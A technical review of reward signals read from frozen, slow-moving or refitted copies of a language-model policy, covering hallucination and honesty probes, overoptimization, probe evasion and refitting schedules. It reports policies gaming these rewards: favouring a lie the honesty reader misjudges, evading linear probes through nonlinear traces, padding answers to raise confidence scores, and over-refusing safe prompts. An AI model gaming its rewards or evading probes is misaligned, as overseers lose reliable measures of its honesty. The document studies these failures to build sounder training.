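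Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to Gemma's activations on this data. One finds the claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two predict Gemini's grade, one for corrections and one for retractions. The claim finder is a small transformer, and the other three use attention to weigh the activations of many tokens, so these readers are much more flexible than a linear probe, which reads a single direction.

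During training, the policy writes an answer and the frozen copy reads it. The first two probes use the copy's activations to flag claims that are probably false. The policy then writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim. The copy reads each repair, and the probe for that type of repair predicts how likely it is to succeed. This prediction is the main part of the reward.

The frozen copy is also prompted to judge whether each repair is readable and specific. An unreadable repair gets a reward of −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. A repair that passes gets the probe's score, up to 0.95 for a correction and about 0.62 for a retraction. These checks make it harder to tell what freezing achieved, because they rule out some degenerate text that the probes alone might have rewarded.

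### How much of the improvement came from training

After 360 updates, the trained policy produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but only when the probes also ran while the model answered. The probes flag a claim, the policy writes 32 possible repairs, and the reward probes help choose one, which stays in the text as the model continues. Without this help, the trained policy produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. Its average answer contained about 15.8 unsupported claims out of roughly 63, down from 17.5.

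| Setup | Fewer false claims in the policy's own writing | Fewer false claims after earlier repairs | False claims repaired | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, with repairs inserted into the answer | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained policy, with repairs kept outside the answer | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained policy, with repairs inserted | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
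| Trained policy, with the best of 32 repairs inserted | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

The original Gemma already had 31% fewer hallucinations when the probes interrupted it. With one repair per claim, training added about 26 percentage points to that reduction. Over half of the final reduction came from how the inserted repairs affected what the model wrote next. Once an answer contains a correction, the model builds less on the error, and it may also become more cautious in general.

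On its own, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not get this result by saying less. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes may have learned to reward such claims, and the evaluation would count them as an improvement. Manual checks of more than 500 examples reduce this concern but can't rule it out.

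Training also had a side effect that the headline figure doesn't show. The probes sometimes flag a true claim by mistake. The original Gemma left such claims alone 37% of the time, but the trained policy did so only 0.1% of the time. Training gave no reward for keeping a claim and some reward for any repair that passed the text checks, so the policy learned to change whatever the probes flagged. The damage is small, because there were only about 1.3 such claims per answer and the total reduction already accounts for them. But the policy learned this habit even though the reward's scores for fixed texts never drifted. In about 3% of answers with inserted repairs, a mistaken repair contradicted the premise of the user's question, and the policy then kept retracting what it wrote.

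Probes make grading about ninety times cheaper, but only in later runs that reuse them. Using Gemini with web search as the grader for the first 300 updates would have cost an estimated $344,064 in search fees, while computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818. Neither figure includes labelling the data for the probes, which involved checking the claims and grading the practice repairs. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, and with one search per request, that labelling would cost roughly $58,000. With labelling included, a single training run would be five to six times cheaper with probes.

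### Do the probes still work on the trained policy?

Prasad and colleagues report that their reward probes worked about equally well on the frozen copy's activations and on the trained policy's own. They had the trained policy write 32 repairs for each flagged claim, then used the probes to choose among them. With either network's activations, the chosen repairs corrected about 23% of the false claims and properly retracted another 32% to 33%.

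This test could have missed moderate damage to the probe. A single repair without selection succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 55% for the selected repairs. Selection helped more with corrections alone, which rose from 17% to 23%, but that still leaves only a few percentage points for detecting a worse probe.

The probes that flag false claims provide a second check. When run on each model's own activations, they caught about 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. Training put less pressure on these probes than on the reward probes, because they only selected which claims to train on and never scored a repair.

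Goodfire concludes that the policy could change its behaviour much more easily than its representations. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment had no comparison run in which the live policy did the scoring, so it can't show that freezing made the difference. In the short harmfulness runs, the original reader stayed just as accurate with a detached reward from the live policy as with a reward from a frozen copy.

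The trained policy also stayed close to the original model. On ordinary answers, the KL divergence between their predictions averaged between 0.013 and 0.019 per token, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 59% of the time. A probe is likely to keep working after such a small change. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer optimization might make evasion easier than learning the behaviour. Their KL penalty would also have allowed more drift in a longer run, because they replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 updates.

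### What a copy cannot read

A frozen copy receives the policy's text and computes its own activations from it. At the start of training, the two networks have the same weights, so their activations match. The copy then stays fixed while the policy changes, so with every update the copy's score reflects less accurately what happens inside the policy.

Whether this matters depends on the concept. In the number puzzles, the model cheated by opening a forbidden file, and the call that opened it appeared in the text, so a larger model with different weights could supply the penalty as well as the policy could. Sincerity is harder to judge from text. Suppose the shop's policy works out in its middle layers that the laptop is refurbished, writes none of this down, and says that it is new. If the prompt contains the listing, the copy can read it and recognize the falsehood, but can't tell whether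 the policy overlooked the listing or ignored it on purpose. If the policy writes out its reasoning, the copy can read that too, but not any computation missing from the text.

Fel and colleagues distinguish between the concepts a model *expresses* and those it *relies on*. Another model can detect that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether a screening model's score depends on the applicant's gender, because that is a fact about the screening model's computation. A frozen copy can therefore supply a reward for expression but not for reliance. Fel and colleagues also warn that when one model reads another, the report may reflect information stored in the reader instead of in the model being read.

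A reward read from a frozen copy of the policy is self-read only in a loose sense. It measures how an earlier version of the policy would represent the text, so the copy is more like an ordinary reward model that shares the policy's starting weights.

The copy also lacks whatever the policy learns later. If the shop starts marking refurbished stock as "Grade R2", the policy can learn what the code means from its training conversations, but the copy can't. Given a listing that says "Grade R2" and an answer that says "new", the copy has no basis for a low honesty score. A frozen teacher in self-supervised learning has the same limit. In the hallucination experiment, the reward therefore favours whatever the original Gemma's activations mark as probably true. If Gemma was confidently wrong about something and the probes never learned to detect that kind of error, training reinforces the mistake.

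### When the policy finds text that scores well

In the harmfulness runs, the frozen copy's score was almost the entire objective. Training on it nearly eliminated harmful answers in short runs, but with extended training, Fel and colleagues found that the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. Both received low harmfulness scores. Those scores may well have been accurate, because moralizing and refusing aren't harmful, but such responses don't answer the prompt.

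Nothing in the reward favoured usefulness. The KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the original model, but a strong enough reward can outweigh it. Summing token scores may also have encouraged length, because each token's cost included the discounted scores of the tokens after it. If every moralizing token scored −1 and the discount were 0.9, the first token's cost would be −4.1 in a passage of 5 tokens and −9.9 in one of 50. Since a lower cost meant a higher reward, the longer passage would be rewarded more. This is only a possible explanation, since it depends on moralizing text having negative scores.

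Freezing the scoring model does not replace a reward for usefulness. The other experiments had safeguards against this decline. In the number puzzles, the policy earned most of its reward by solving the puzzle. The hallucination experiment used text checks, and its policy showed no comparable decline over 360 updates.

An outside judge that reads only text can also serve as a fixed reward. Fel and colleagues compared their method with DPO and RAFT, which both used StrongREJECT, the measure of harmful compliance, as a frozen judge. RAFT samples several answers and trains the model on the best ones. Two of the measures below are especially informative. One starts the model's answer with words of compliance, which makes refusing harder, and the other uses safe prompts that played no part in selecting the models.

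| Training of Mistral | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a compliant opening | Safe prompts answered | Original reader's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO with the text judge | 0.25 | 0.55 | 91% | 0.86 |
| RAFT with the text judge | 0.27 | 0.74 | 86% | 0.87 |
| Reward from the frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% | 0.84 |

The activation reward reduced harm much further, even though StrongREJECT graded the final answers, which should have favoured the methods trained on it. But the model trained with the activation reward refused a third of the safe prompts. The training algorithms also differed, and the activation reward gave feedback on every token, so its advantage may not come from reading activations. For the original reader, both kinds of frozen scorer did about equally well.

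### Overoptimization of a fixed reward

Developers ran into the same problem earlier with learned reward models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a reward model to people's preferences, usually freeze it, and train a policy to maximize its score. The score may keep rising after the answers start to get worse, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in 2022 as *reward model overoptimization*. A frozen copy with a fixed reader has the same structure, and its reader was also fitted to a limited set of examples.

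A small calculation shows how this happens without any change in the scores. Suppose the shop's original model gives an honest answer 50% of the time, a plain lie 49.9% of the time, and a lie that opens with "To be completely open with you" 0.1% of the time. The frozen reader scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 1. Training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

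π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(score(y) / β)

A smaller β allows more optimization.

| β | Honest answer | Plain lie | Lie with the honest-sounding opening | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.501 |
| 0.2 | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.773 |
| 0.05 | 90.2% | Almost 0% | 9.8% | 0.820 |
| 0.02 | 2.2% | Almost 0% | 97.8% | 0.996 |

Moderate optimization makes the model much more honest, because the reader is right about nearly everything the original model writes. Stronger optimization favours the one lie the reader misjudges. The average score rises throughout, so the failure can't be detected from it. Testing the reader on the original model's answers would not reveal the problem either, since that lie appears only once in a thousand samples.

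Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors in a fixed reward matter. Their model has a single prompt, a simple *linear softmax* policy and exact gradients. They compare training on an imperfect reward with training on the correct one. The two policies differ by at most ε throughout training if the original model's total probability of writing a misjudged answer is no more than

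2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, B is the length of the longest feature vector that describes an answer, and T is the training time. ε limits how much the two policies can differ in the probability of any set of answers.

The guarantee weakens very quickly as training time increases, because the time appears in an exponent. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε at 0.05, the guarantee requires the misjudged answers to have a combined probability of at most about 1 in 1,500 when T is 0.5, and about 1 in 220,000 when T is 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the policies may stay close for much longer than it guarantees. It still supports the pattern in the shop example, where rare errors are harmless at first but may not stay harmless.

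The direction of an error also matters. If the reader scores an answer below the policy's initial average, that answer usually doesn't become more likely, so the size of the error matters little unless the answer was the best one available. An undeserved high score is more dangerous. Ordinary ranking accuracy and AUROC treat all misrankings alike. Shang and colleagues developed versions that account for how harmful each misranking is. These usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A frozen reader's AUROC before training is therefore an incomplete guide to how well it will work as a reward.

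Training can also get stuck on mediocre answers. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's *logit*, the number that determines its probability, grows at the rate

probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

The probability of an evasive answer with probability 0.3 and advantage 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.06, while that of an excellent answer with probability 0.05 and advantage 0.5 grows at only 0.025. The policy moves towards evasion first because it already produces evasive answers often, and it can stay there for a long time.

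In the hallucination experiment, the policy similarly learned to retract claims before it learned to correct them, because retracting is easier. With repairs kept outside the answer, the share of false claims that the policy properly retracted rose from 13% to 50% in the first 60 updates, while the share it corrected fell from 4% to under 3%. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this and reduced the retraction reward by an adjustable penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of the repairs. By the end, the policy corrected 17% of the false claims and retracted 36%. The early shift toward retraction could happen even with accurate reward probes, because both behaviours were rewarded.

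### Frozen features without a concept

A frozen network can also be useful as a reward without representing anything in particular. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It uses a network f with random weights that never change, and a second network g that learns to predict f's output for everything the agent observes. The reward for an observation s is the prediction error:

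reward = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The error shrinks as g learns about familiar situations, so the agent earns more reward by going somewhere new. Freezing f prevents a collapse known from self-supervised learning. If f could also learn, both networks could reduce the error to zero by producing the same constant output for every observation, which would remove the reward everywhere before the agent had explored anything.

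Here too, freezing f protects the measurement, but the agent can still collect the reward in ways nobody intended. For example, a screen that shows a new random picture every second could keep the agent watching for as long as g fails to predict f's output for the next picture.

Random features are good enough for this purpose because they only have to stay constant and differ between situations. An honesty reader must also correctly score answers that did not exist when the developer fitted it, and freezing the reader does not make those scores more accurate.

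## Should the reader be updated as the policy learns?

A reader fitted before training may give wrong results as the policy learns, because it was fitted to the network's earlier activations. A frozen copy lacks any facts the policy has learned since the copy was made. Updating the scorer could fix both problems, but it could also pass the policy's errors on to the scorer. If the shop's model comes to represent repaired laptops as new, a scorer built from its current weights will also represent them as new.

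A developer can let a copy of the weights follow the policy as it learns, or refit the reader to labelled examples. Only the labels add information from outside the network, since copied weights contain just what the policy has already learned.

### A slow copy of the policy

In the two-answer example with a shared weight, the policy gives the honest answer with probability p = sigmoid(t), and the live policy scores the honest answer 1 and the false one 0.5t. Now let a slow copy with weight s do the scoring, so that the false answer scores 0.5s. With a detached reward and a learning rate of 1, each update changes the two weights as follows:

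t ← t + p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5s)

s ← αs + (1 − α)t

The policy stops changing only when 0.5s = 1, or s = 2. The copy stops changing only when s = t. Training can therefore settle only at t = 2, where both answers score 1 and the policy still gives the false answer 12% of the time. The averaging rate α changes how the policy gets to this point but does not move the point itself.

When t first reaches 2, the copy lags and still scores the false answer well below the honest one, so the policy keeps improving past 2 until the copy catches up.

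| Share of the copy replaced at each update | Highest probability of the honest answer | When the policy reaches it | Probability where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (live policy) | 88% | Only at the end, ever more slowly | 88% |
| 2% | 96% | After about 60 updates | 88% |
| 0.4%, the rate in BYOL | 99% | After about 180 updates | 88% |
| None (frozen copy) | Approaches 100% | Never quite | 100% |

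If the copy replaces 2% of itself at each update, its weight passes 2 after about 60 updates, and the false answer then scores higher than the honest one. The probability of the honest answer falls to about 79% by update 180, then swings around its resting point of 88% by shrinking amounts. These swings occur whenever the copy replaces less than about 21% of itself at each update. A faster copy approaches the resting point smoothly, much like the live policy.

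A slow copy is therefore useful if the developer stops training at the right moment, but the score doesn't show when that is. Between updates 60 and 140, the probability of an honest answer falls from 96% to 89%, while the average score rises from 1.00 to 1.03. The developer would need a separate test of honesty to notice the decline.

Averaging is better at removing random fluctuations. If independent noise disturbs the policy's weight at each update, the variance of that noise in the copy is smaller by a factor of

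(1 − α) / (1 + α)

At BYOL's rate, this leaves 0.2% of the variance. But the false answer's score in the example rises steadily, so an average would follow it after a delay. If the drift instead made the reader more accurate, the copy would delay that benefit too.

### What anchors a target network

Slow copies are common in reinforcement learning, where they work partly because something outside the network determines where learning should end. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the total future reward it can expect after each action, counting later rewards for less. Its target for an action is

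r + γ × (the best estimate for the next situation)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The target depends on the agent's own estimates, so it moves whenever they change. In deep Q-networks, Mnih and colleagues (2015) made the target more stable by taking the estimate from a *target network*, a copy of the network that they updated to the current version only periodically.

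Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. The correct value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the copy's estimate starts at 0, the first target is 1. Once the agent learns this value and refreshes the copy, the target becomes 1.9, and after the next refresh it is 2.71. If the estimate starts at 50, the first two targets are 46 and 42.4. Each refresh reduces the distance from 10 by a tenth, so the delay affects how long learning takes but not the final value.

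The reward and the discount together provide this anchor. Without them (r = 0 and γ = 1), any estimate would match its own target. The slow copy in the shop has a similar problem, because it can match the policy at any t and the averaging rule doesn't favour weights that make the reader accurate. The comparison with Q-learning is limited, though, because Q-learning is guaranteed to converge when each situation has its own entry in a table, but a large network can diverge even with a target network.

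### A curiosity reward with moving targets

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) is a closer precedent. It rewards an agent for reaching situations that it can't yet predict. A world model predicts the representations of future observations, and a slow copy of its encoder computes the targets from what the agent later observes. At each update, the copy's weights move 1% of the way toward the encoder's current weights. The reward for an observation is the total error of the predictions made about it.

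The world model learns to reduce this error, while the policy learns to seek it out. As in BYOL, a stop-gradient on the target prevents the world model from reducing the error by directly changing the targets. In the main design, the policy and the world model also share an encoder, so the network being trained helps compute its own reward.

Guo and colleagues compared moving targets with frozen ones on ten Atari games that are hard to explore, and the agent with frozen targets did much worse. On eight tasks in three-dimensional worlds, the frozen-target agent did poorly on most but matched the moving-target agent on one that mainly required moving around. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting frozen targets, which are random features, encourages an agent to visit new places but not to handle objects or use tools, as the other tasks required.

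This is evidence for updating, but only compared with a weak alternative, a frozen network with random weights. A frozen copy of a language model already represents a great deal about honesty and harm, so updating can add much less in the shop than in BYOL-Explore.

BYOL-Explore also has two sources of outside feedback that an honesty reward lacks. The first is the game's own reward, which the agent usually receives as well. In the Atari experiments, the curiosity reward had a weight of only 0.1. The game's reward isn't essential, because the agent explored more than 20 rooms on average without it in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The second source is always present. The targets come from later observations, so events in the game can contradict a prediction. When the shop's model tells a customer that the laptop is new, no later observation in its training tests the claim.

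A curiosity reward also doesn't have to keep the same meaning throughout training. It is supposed to disappear as situations become familiar, and the learned features may change as long as they remain informative. An honesty score, however, has to measure the same concept at update 1,000 as it did at update 1.

### Refitting the reader to labelled examples

Refitting changes where learning ends in the two-answer example. Suppose the developer refits the reader at weight t₀, which resets the honest answer's score to 1 and the false answer's to 0. Until the next refit, the live policy's false answer scores

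0.5(t − t₀)

The gap closes only if t rises by 2 after a refit. Each refit restores the full gap, so repeated refits let the probability of the honest answer keep approaching 1, as it does with a frozen copy. This assumes the labels are correct and a linear reader can still separate the two answers.

An answer that was false before training is still false afterwards, so the developer can run the old labelled answers through the current network and fit a new reader with little extra work. This corrects for changes in the activations, but the old answers won't include kinds of lie that the policy has since learned. To cover those, someone has to label new answers.

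The developer could save this effort by using the highest-scoring fresh answers as honest examples, but that would be safe only while the reader still ranks answers correctly. In the slow-copy example, the false answer scores higher than the honest one for a while after update 60. Refitting the reader to its own labels during that period would make a temporary error permanent.

Fel and colleagues tested refitting in their Waterbirds experiment, which penalized a bird classifier for relying on the background. They estimated the background's direction from 128 images of 64 birds, each shown once against land and once against water. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

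When the direction was kept fixed, the classifier stopped depending on it and worst-group accuracy improved. But the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction from the same images realigned the penalty with the background. Doing this every 50 updates raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

The reader had to be refreshed before the network relearned to use the background. Dependence on the current direction dropped sharply after each refresh, but grew back if the next one came too late. How quickly it grows back depends on the learning rate and on how much the background would help with the task, so an interval that works for one task may be too long for another. Each refresh also removes the benefit the network has just regained from the background, which creates new pressure to represent the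 background somewhere else.

Refitting is not always necessary. Fel and colleagues also penalized a language model for relying on sycophancy as it learned from preference data. Both fixed and refitted directions kept sycophancy low, and the model still gained most of the other benefits of training.

### When refits come too often

Refitting as often as possible might be enough if regrowth were the only problem, but an experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests a limit to this approach. They trained a small simulated network on a task in which one unwanted feature was useful, and repeatedly removed the linear trace of that feature from a middle layer. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

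They then tested how well linear and nonlinear readers could recover the feature, using R², the share of the feature's variation that a reader can predict, from 0 for none to 1 for all. They also measured accuracy just after a new removal to test whether the network still depended on a linear trace.

| Interval between refits | Linear reader's R² | Accuracy after a new removal | What the network had learned |
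|---|---|---|---|
| 20 updates or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 50% | A new linear trace, mixed with useful features |
| 10 updates or fewer | At most 0.014 | About 80% | A trace that only a nonlinear reader could find |

When refits were slow, the network had time to rebuild a linear trace of the unwanted feature. This trace overlapped with features the task needed, so removing it also damaged them, and accuracy fell below what was possible without the unwanted feature.

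Frequently refitting the reader removed each linear trace of the feature while it was still small, but did not remove a nonlinear trace that grew slowly. A nonlinear reader recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99. The network was still using the feature at nearly full strength, but a developer with only a linear reader would have concluded that it was gone.

This kind of trace helps the network only if later layers can decode it. When the network had only a linear output above the middle layer, a nonlinear reader still found the feature, but the network's accuracy fell to 50%.

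The result comes from one run of a very simple network, but something similar can happen in a real one. On Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that removes linear traces of a concept, to a middle layer of the image model. A new linear reader then had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, while a nonlinear reader stayed above 0.98, and linear readers worked again two layers later.

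In all these experiments, gradients passed through the constraint. The Waterbirds penalty pushed directly on the activations it measured. In the simulated network, gradients from the task passed through the layer that removed the feature and rebuilt the feature in the directions that remained. A detached reward does neither. The activations may still drift, but the intervals of 10, 20 and 50 updates don't show how quickly a detached reader goes out of date, or whether frequent refits would encourage a nonlinear trace.

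The few comparisons with detached rewards show little benefit from refitting. In the harmfulness experiments, the original reader stayed about equally accurate whether the reward came from a refitted reader on the live policy or a fixed reader on a frozen copy. In their coding task, Taufeeque and colleagues periodically retrained their probes on the policy's current activations. This had little effect on how honest the policies became or on how the dishonest ones avoided the probe. Retraining can correct an outdated reader, but it may not help if the policy has found text that misleads the new reader too.

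### A frozen judge that did worse

Some experiments with language models seem to favour an updated scorer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident in its own answers. The reward is the model's *self-certainty*, which measures how far its predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, the certainty at one position is

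−(1/V) Σⱼ log(V × pⱼ)

and the reward is the average over the answer. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, while 90% and 10% would score about 0.51.

A reward computed from the model's output probabilities doesn't need a reader fitted to a concept, but it still raises the question of which version of the model should do the scoring. When the live policy scored itself on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, rose from 67% to 79%. Training with the correct answers brought it to 83%.

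Zhao and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the base model score the policy's answers. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to add another problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. The frozen model was very confident about this extra text, which raised the average confidence. Answers became much longer, and accuracy on new problems collapsed. When the live policy did the scoring, training remained stable.

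The result counts against the idea that a frozen scorer is always safer, but the failure came from the text being scored, not from drift in the scorer. The base model would have scored a given text the same at any point in training, but it rewarded content irrelevant to the question. Checking that each answer addressed only the question might have prevented this, much as text checks did in the hallucination experiment.

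It is less clear why the live scorer resisted. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its scores changing along with the policy. The live model may also have become more confident about its ordinary answers, so extra easy text added less to the average. If an answer has a certainty of 10 and an addition of equal length has 20, the addition raises the average by 5. Once the answer reaches 18, the same addition raises it by only 1. But GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so the smaller gain could matter just as much.

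In another test, they used self-certainty directly as a loss instead of a policy-gradient reward. This sent gradients into the confidence score, and performance collapsed. In their experiments, the live policy could therefore safely do the scoring only when the score was detached.

### Learning from a slow teacher

Later experiments suggest that live scoring can also be unstable. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained several models with self-certainty read from the live policy, and they report that accuracy on held-out problems collapsed during training on two of their three sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DAPO-14k. Zhao and colleagues also trained on MATH, and the two groups' models overlapped, so neither the data nor the choice of models clearly explains why their results differ. Live scoring may be stable only under some training settings.

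*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) borrows the slow teacher from BYOL and DINO. For each mathematics problem, the teacher writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The policy's reward is 1 if its own final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the policy's, following the same moving-average rule as for s in the two-answer example.

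An updated teacher can provide better labels because voting improves on a single attempt when most attempts are right. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each attempt is correct 60% of the time. A majority of nine independent attempts is correct 73% of the time, and a policy that learns from these votes may become a better teacher. But if each attempt is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 27% of the time, and learning from the votes reinforces the wrong answer.

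Zhang and colleagues compared the slow teacher with a frozen teacher and with labels voted by the live policy itself. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of test problems, after training on DAPO-14k:

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live policy | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
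| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Correct answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The slow teacher did best among the three methods that didn't use correct answers, but on AIME, the hardest set, it still did much worse than training with correct answers. Its labels became more accurate during training, while the frozen teacher's accuracy stayed flat.

When the live policy supplied the labels, their accuracy improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. In one example, the policy's reasoning correctly reached 142, but its final answer was 0. If every attempt ends in 0, the attempts all agree and earn the full reward. The scores in the table are much better than this collapse would suggest, perhaps because they come from checkpoints saved before it.

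Zhang and colleagues also tried getting disagreement from rephrased questions, using the majority answer to one version of each question as the label for the other. The two versions are similar to the two views of an image in self-supervised learning. Training this way was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, where training with the slow teacher remained stable.

The slow teacher's success may not contradict the two-answer example, in which averaging did not change where learning ended, because the experiments may have stopped before the teacher caught up with the policy. The teacher's α started at 0.99 and rose to 0.9999, so the number of updates needed to replace half of its old weights grew from about 69 to about 6,900. After 300 updates on this schedule, the original model would still make up more than a fifth of the teacher's average. The teacher would be almost frozen by then,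 so the runs can't show what happens once a slow copy fully catches up.

Voting may also work less well for honesty than for mathematics, where correct solutions to a problem all lead to the same answer and mistakes often lead to different ones. In the shop, the model's votes can agree on the false answer "it is new" as easily as on the true one. If the original model usually lies about refurbished laptops, a slow teacher that learns from its own votes will reinforce the lie.

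| Scoring model | Confidence reward (Zhao and colleagues) | Voted labels (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy | Stable | Collapsed |
| Slow copy | Not tested | Stable, with improving labels |
| Frozen copy | Exploited after about 100 updates | Labels did not improve; usually lower scores than with the slow copy |

Zhao and colleagues suggest periodic updates, or a mixture of fixed and live scoring, for larger experiments. A developer with an honesty reader could similarly keep the scoring model frozen for a while, then replace it with a newer copy of the policy and refit the reader to answers labelled by an outside judge. Before using the new model and reader, the developer could check that they rank a separate set of labelled answers at least as well as the old pair. That set would need both old and recent answers, since the policy may have learned to lie in ways the old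 answers don't show.

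## Would a variance constraint keep the reader tied to its concept?

A variance constraint penalizes a network when some quantity stops varying, as VICReg and LeJEPA do for image features. It requires no labels, whereas refitting a reader requires new ones as the policy learns new ways to lie. The constraint could keep a self-read reward from saturating, but it could not prevent decoupling, because variance measures how spread out the scores are, regardless of which answers score high. No published study appears to have tested a variance constraint on a self-read reward, so the evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments with related methods.

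### Activations, scores and rewards

The shop's developer could require variation in the activations, in the reader's scores across a batch of answers to different prompts, or in the rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. In the penalties below, sd is the standard deviation, d is the number of entries in an activation, and c is a minimum the developer chooses.

| What has to vary | Penalty | How training can satisfy it |
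|---|---|---|
| Activations h across a batch | (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sd(hⱼ)) | By changing the activations in any direction |
| Reader's scores z across a batch | max(0, c − sd(z)) | By changing the activations along the reader's direction |
| Detached rewards r within a group | max(0, c − sd(r)) | By writing more varied answers |

Varying activations do not guarantee varying scores. If the reader's weights w are (1, 1) and every activation has the form (a, −a), both entries can vary, but the score a + (−a) is always zero. VICReg's covariance penalty would discourage this, because the two entries are perfectly negatively correlated. If every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated, the variance of the score equals the squared length of w, so the scores vary unless w is zero.

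Scores can also vary across the batch without giving the policy any training signal. Suppose every answer to one question scores 0.9 and every answer to another scores 0.1. The batch has a standard deviation of 0.4, but GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same question, so every advantage is zero.

Setting a minimum standard deviation for the rewards within each group would address this directly, but the policy determines which answers the group contains. If honest answers score 1, false answers score 0, and the policy is honest with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). A minimum of 0.3 requires p to be at most 0.9, so the model would have to lie at least 10% of the time. Image networks don't have this conflict because they don't control which images they are given.

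The penalties on activations and scores have a different drawback. They work by sending gradients into the activations, so they bring back a direct term that a detached reward had removed. While the scores' standard deviation is below c, the penalty pushes each score by an amount proportional to

(zᵢ − batch mean) / sd(z)

If the scores could move independently, the variance constraint would spread them out without changing their order. A false answer that already scored above an honest one would end up further above it.

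### Swapped scores and rotated features

Four answers about the laptop show what a variance constraint can detect. Answers A and B are honest, C and D are false, and each pair has one curt and one friendly answer.

| Reader | A: honest, curt | B: honest, friendly | C: false, curt | D: false, friendly | Variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
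| Measures friendliness | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Saturated | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A variance constraint detects only the saturated reader. The other three all have mean 0 and the same variance, even though one ranks every pair correctly and another ranks every pair backwards.

Adding a covariance constraint does not help. Let the first entry of each activation represent honesty and the second friendliness, so that A is (1, −1), B is (1, 1), C is (−1, −1) and D is (−1, 1). Both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. A reader with weights (1, 0) is accurate. If training rotates all four activations by 180 degrees, the same reader produces the swapped scores. A quarter turn clockwise makes it measure friendliness. For any rotation R, the new covariance matrix is

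R I Rᵀ = I

so the constraint still holds exactly. LeJEPA's isotropic Gaussian also looks the same after any rotation.

The harmfulness experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest that this weakness matters in practice. After gradients had passed through the probe for 400 updates, the original reader ranked answers worse than chance, and the activation vectors had grown longer. This training would probably not have violated a minimum-spread constraint.

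### Does reinforcement learning shrink representations?

A variance constraint would be more useful if reinforcement learning tended to make representations less varied, and there is evidence that it does in small networks. Kumar and colleagues (2021) and Lyle and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to estimate future reward lose *feature rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which their features vary. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same loss in policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change an action's probability.

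Feature rank here is the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the features' total squared size. If three directions account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, the rank is 2. The policy's rank eventually fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests with simulated robots. More training on each batch of experience made the rank fall sooner. Performance collapsed in three of the games and in three of the four robot tasks.

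After a collapse, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, and the policy chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. A developer who monitored only the randomness of the policy's actions would have missed the problem, because that randomness was high within each situation.

PPO's limit on each update did not prevent this. It applies separately to each situation in the batch, on the assumption that an update for one situation hardly affects the others. When features shrink to a single direction, an update for one situation changes the probabilities in all of them and can push some past the limit.

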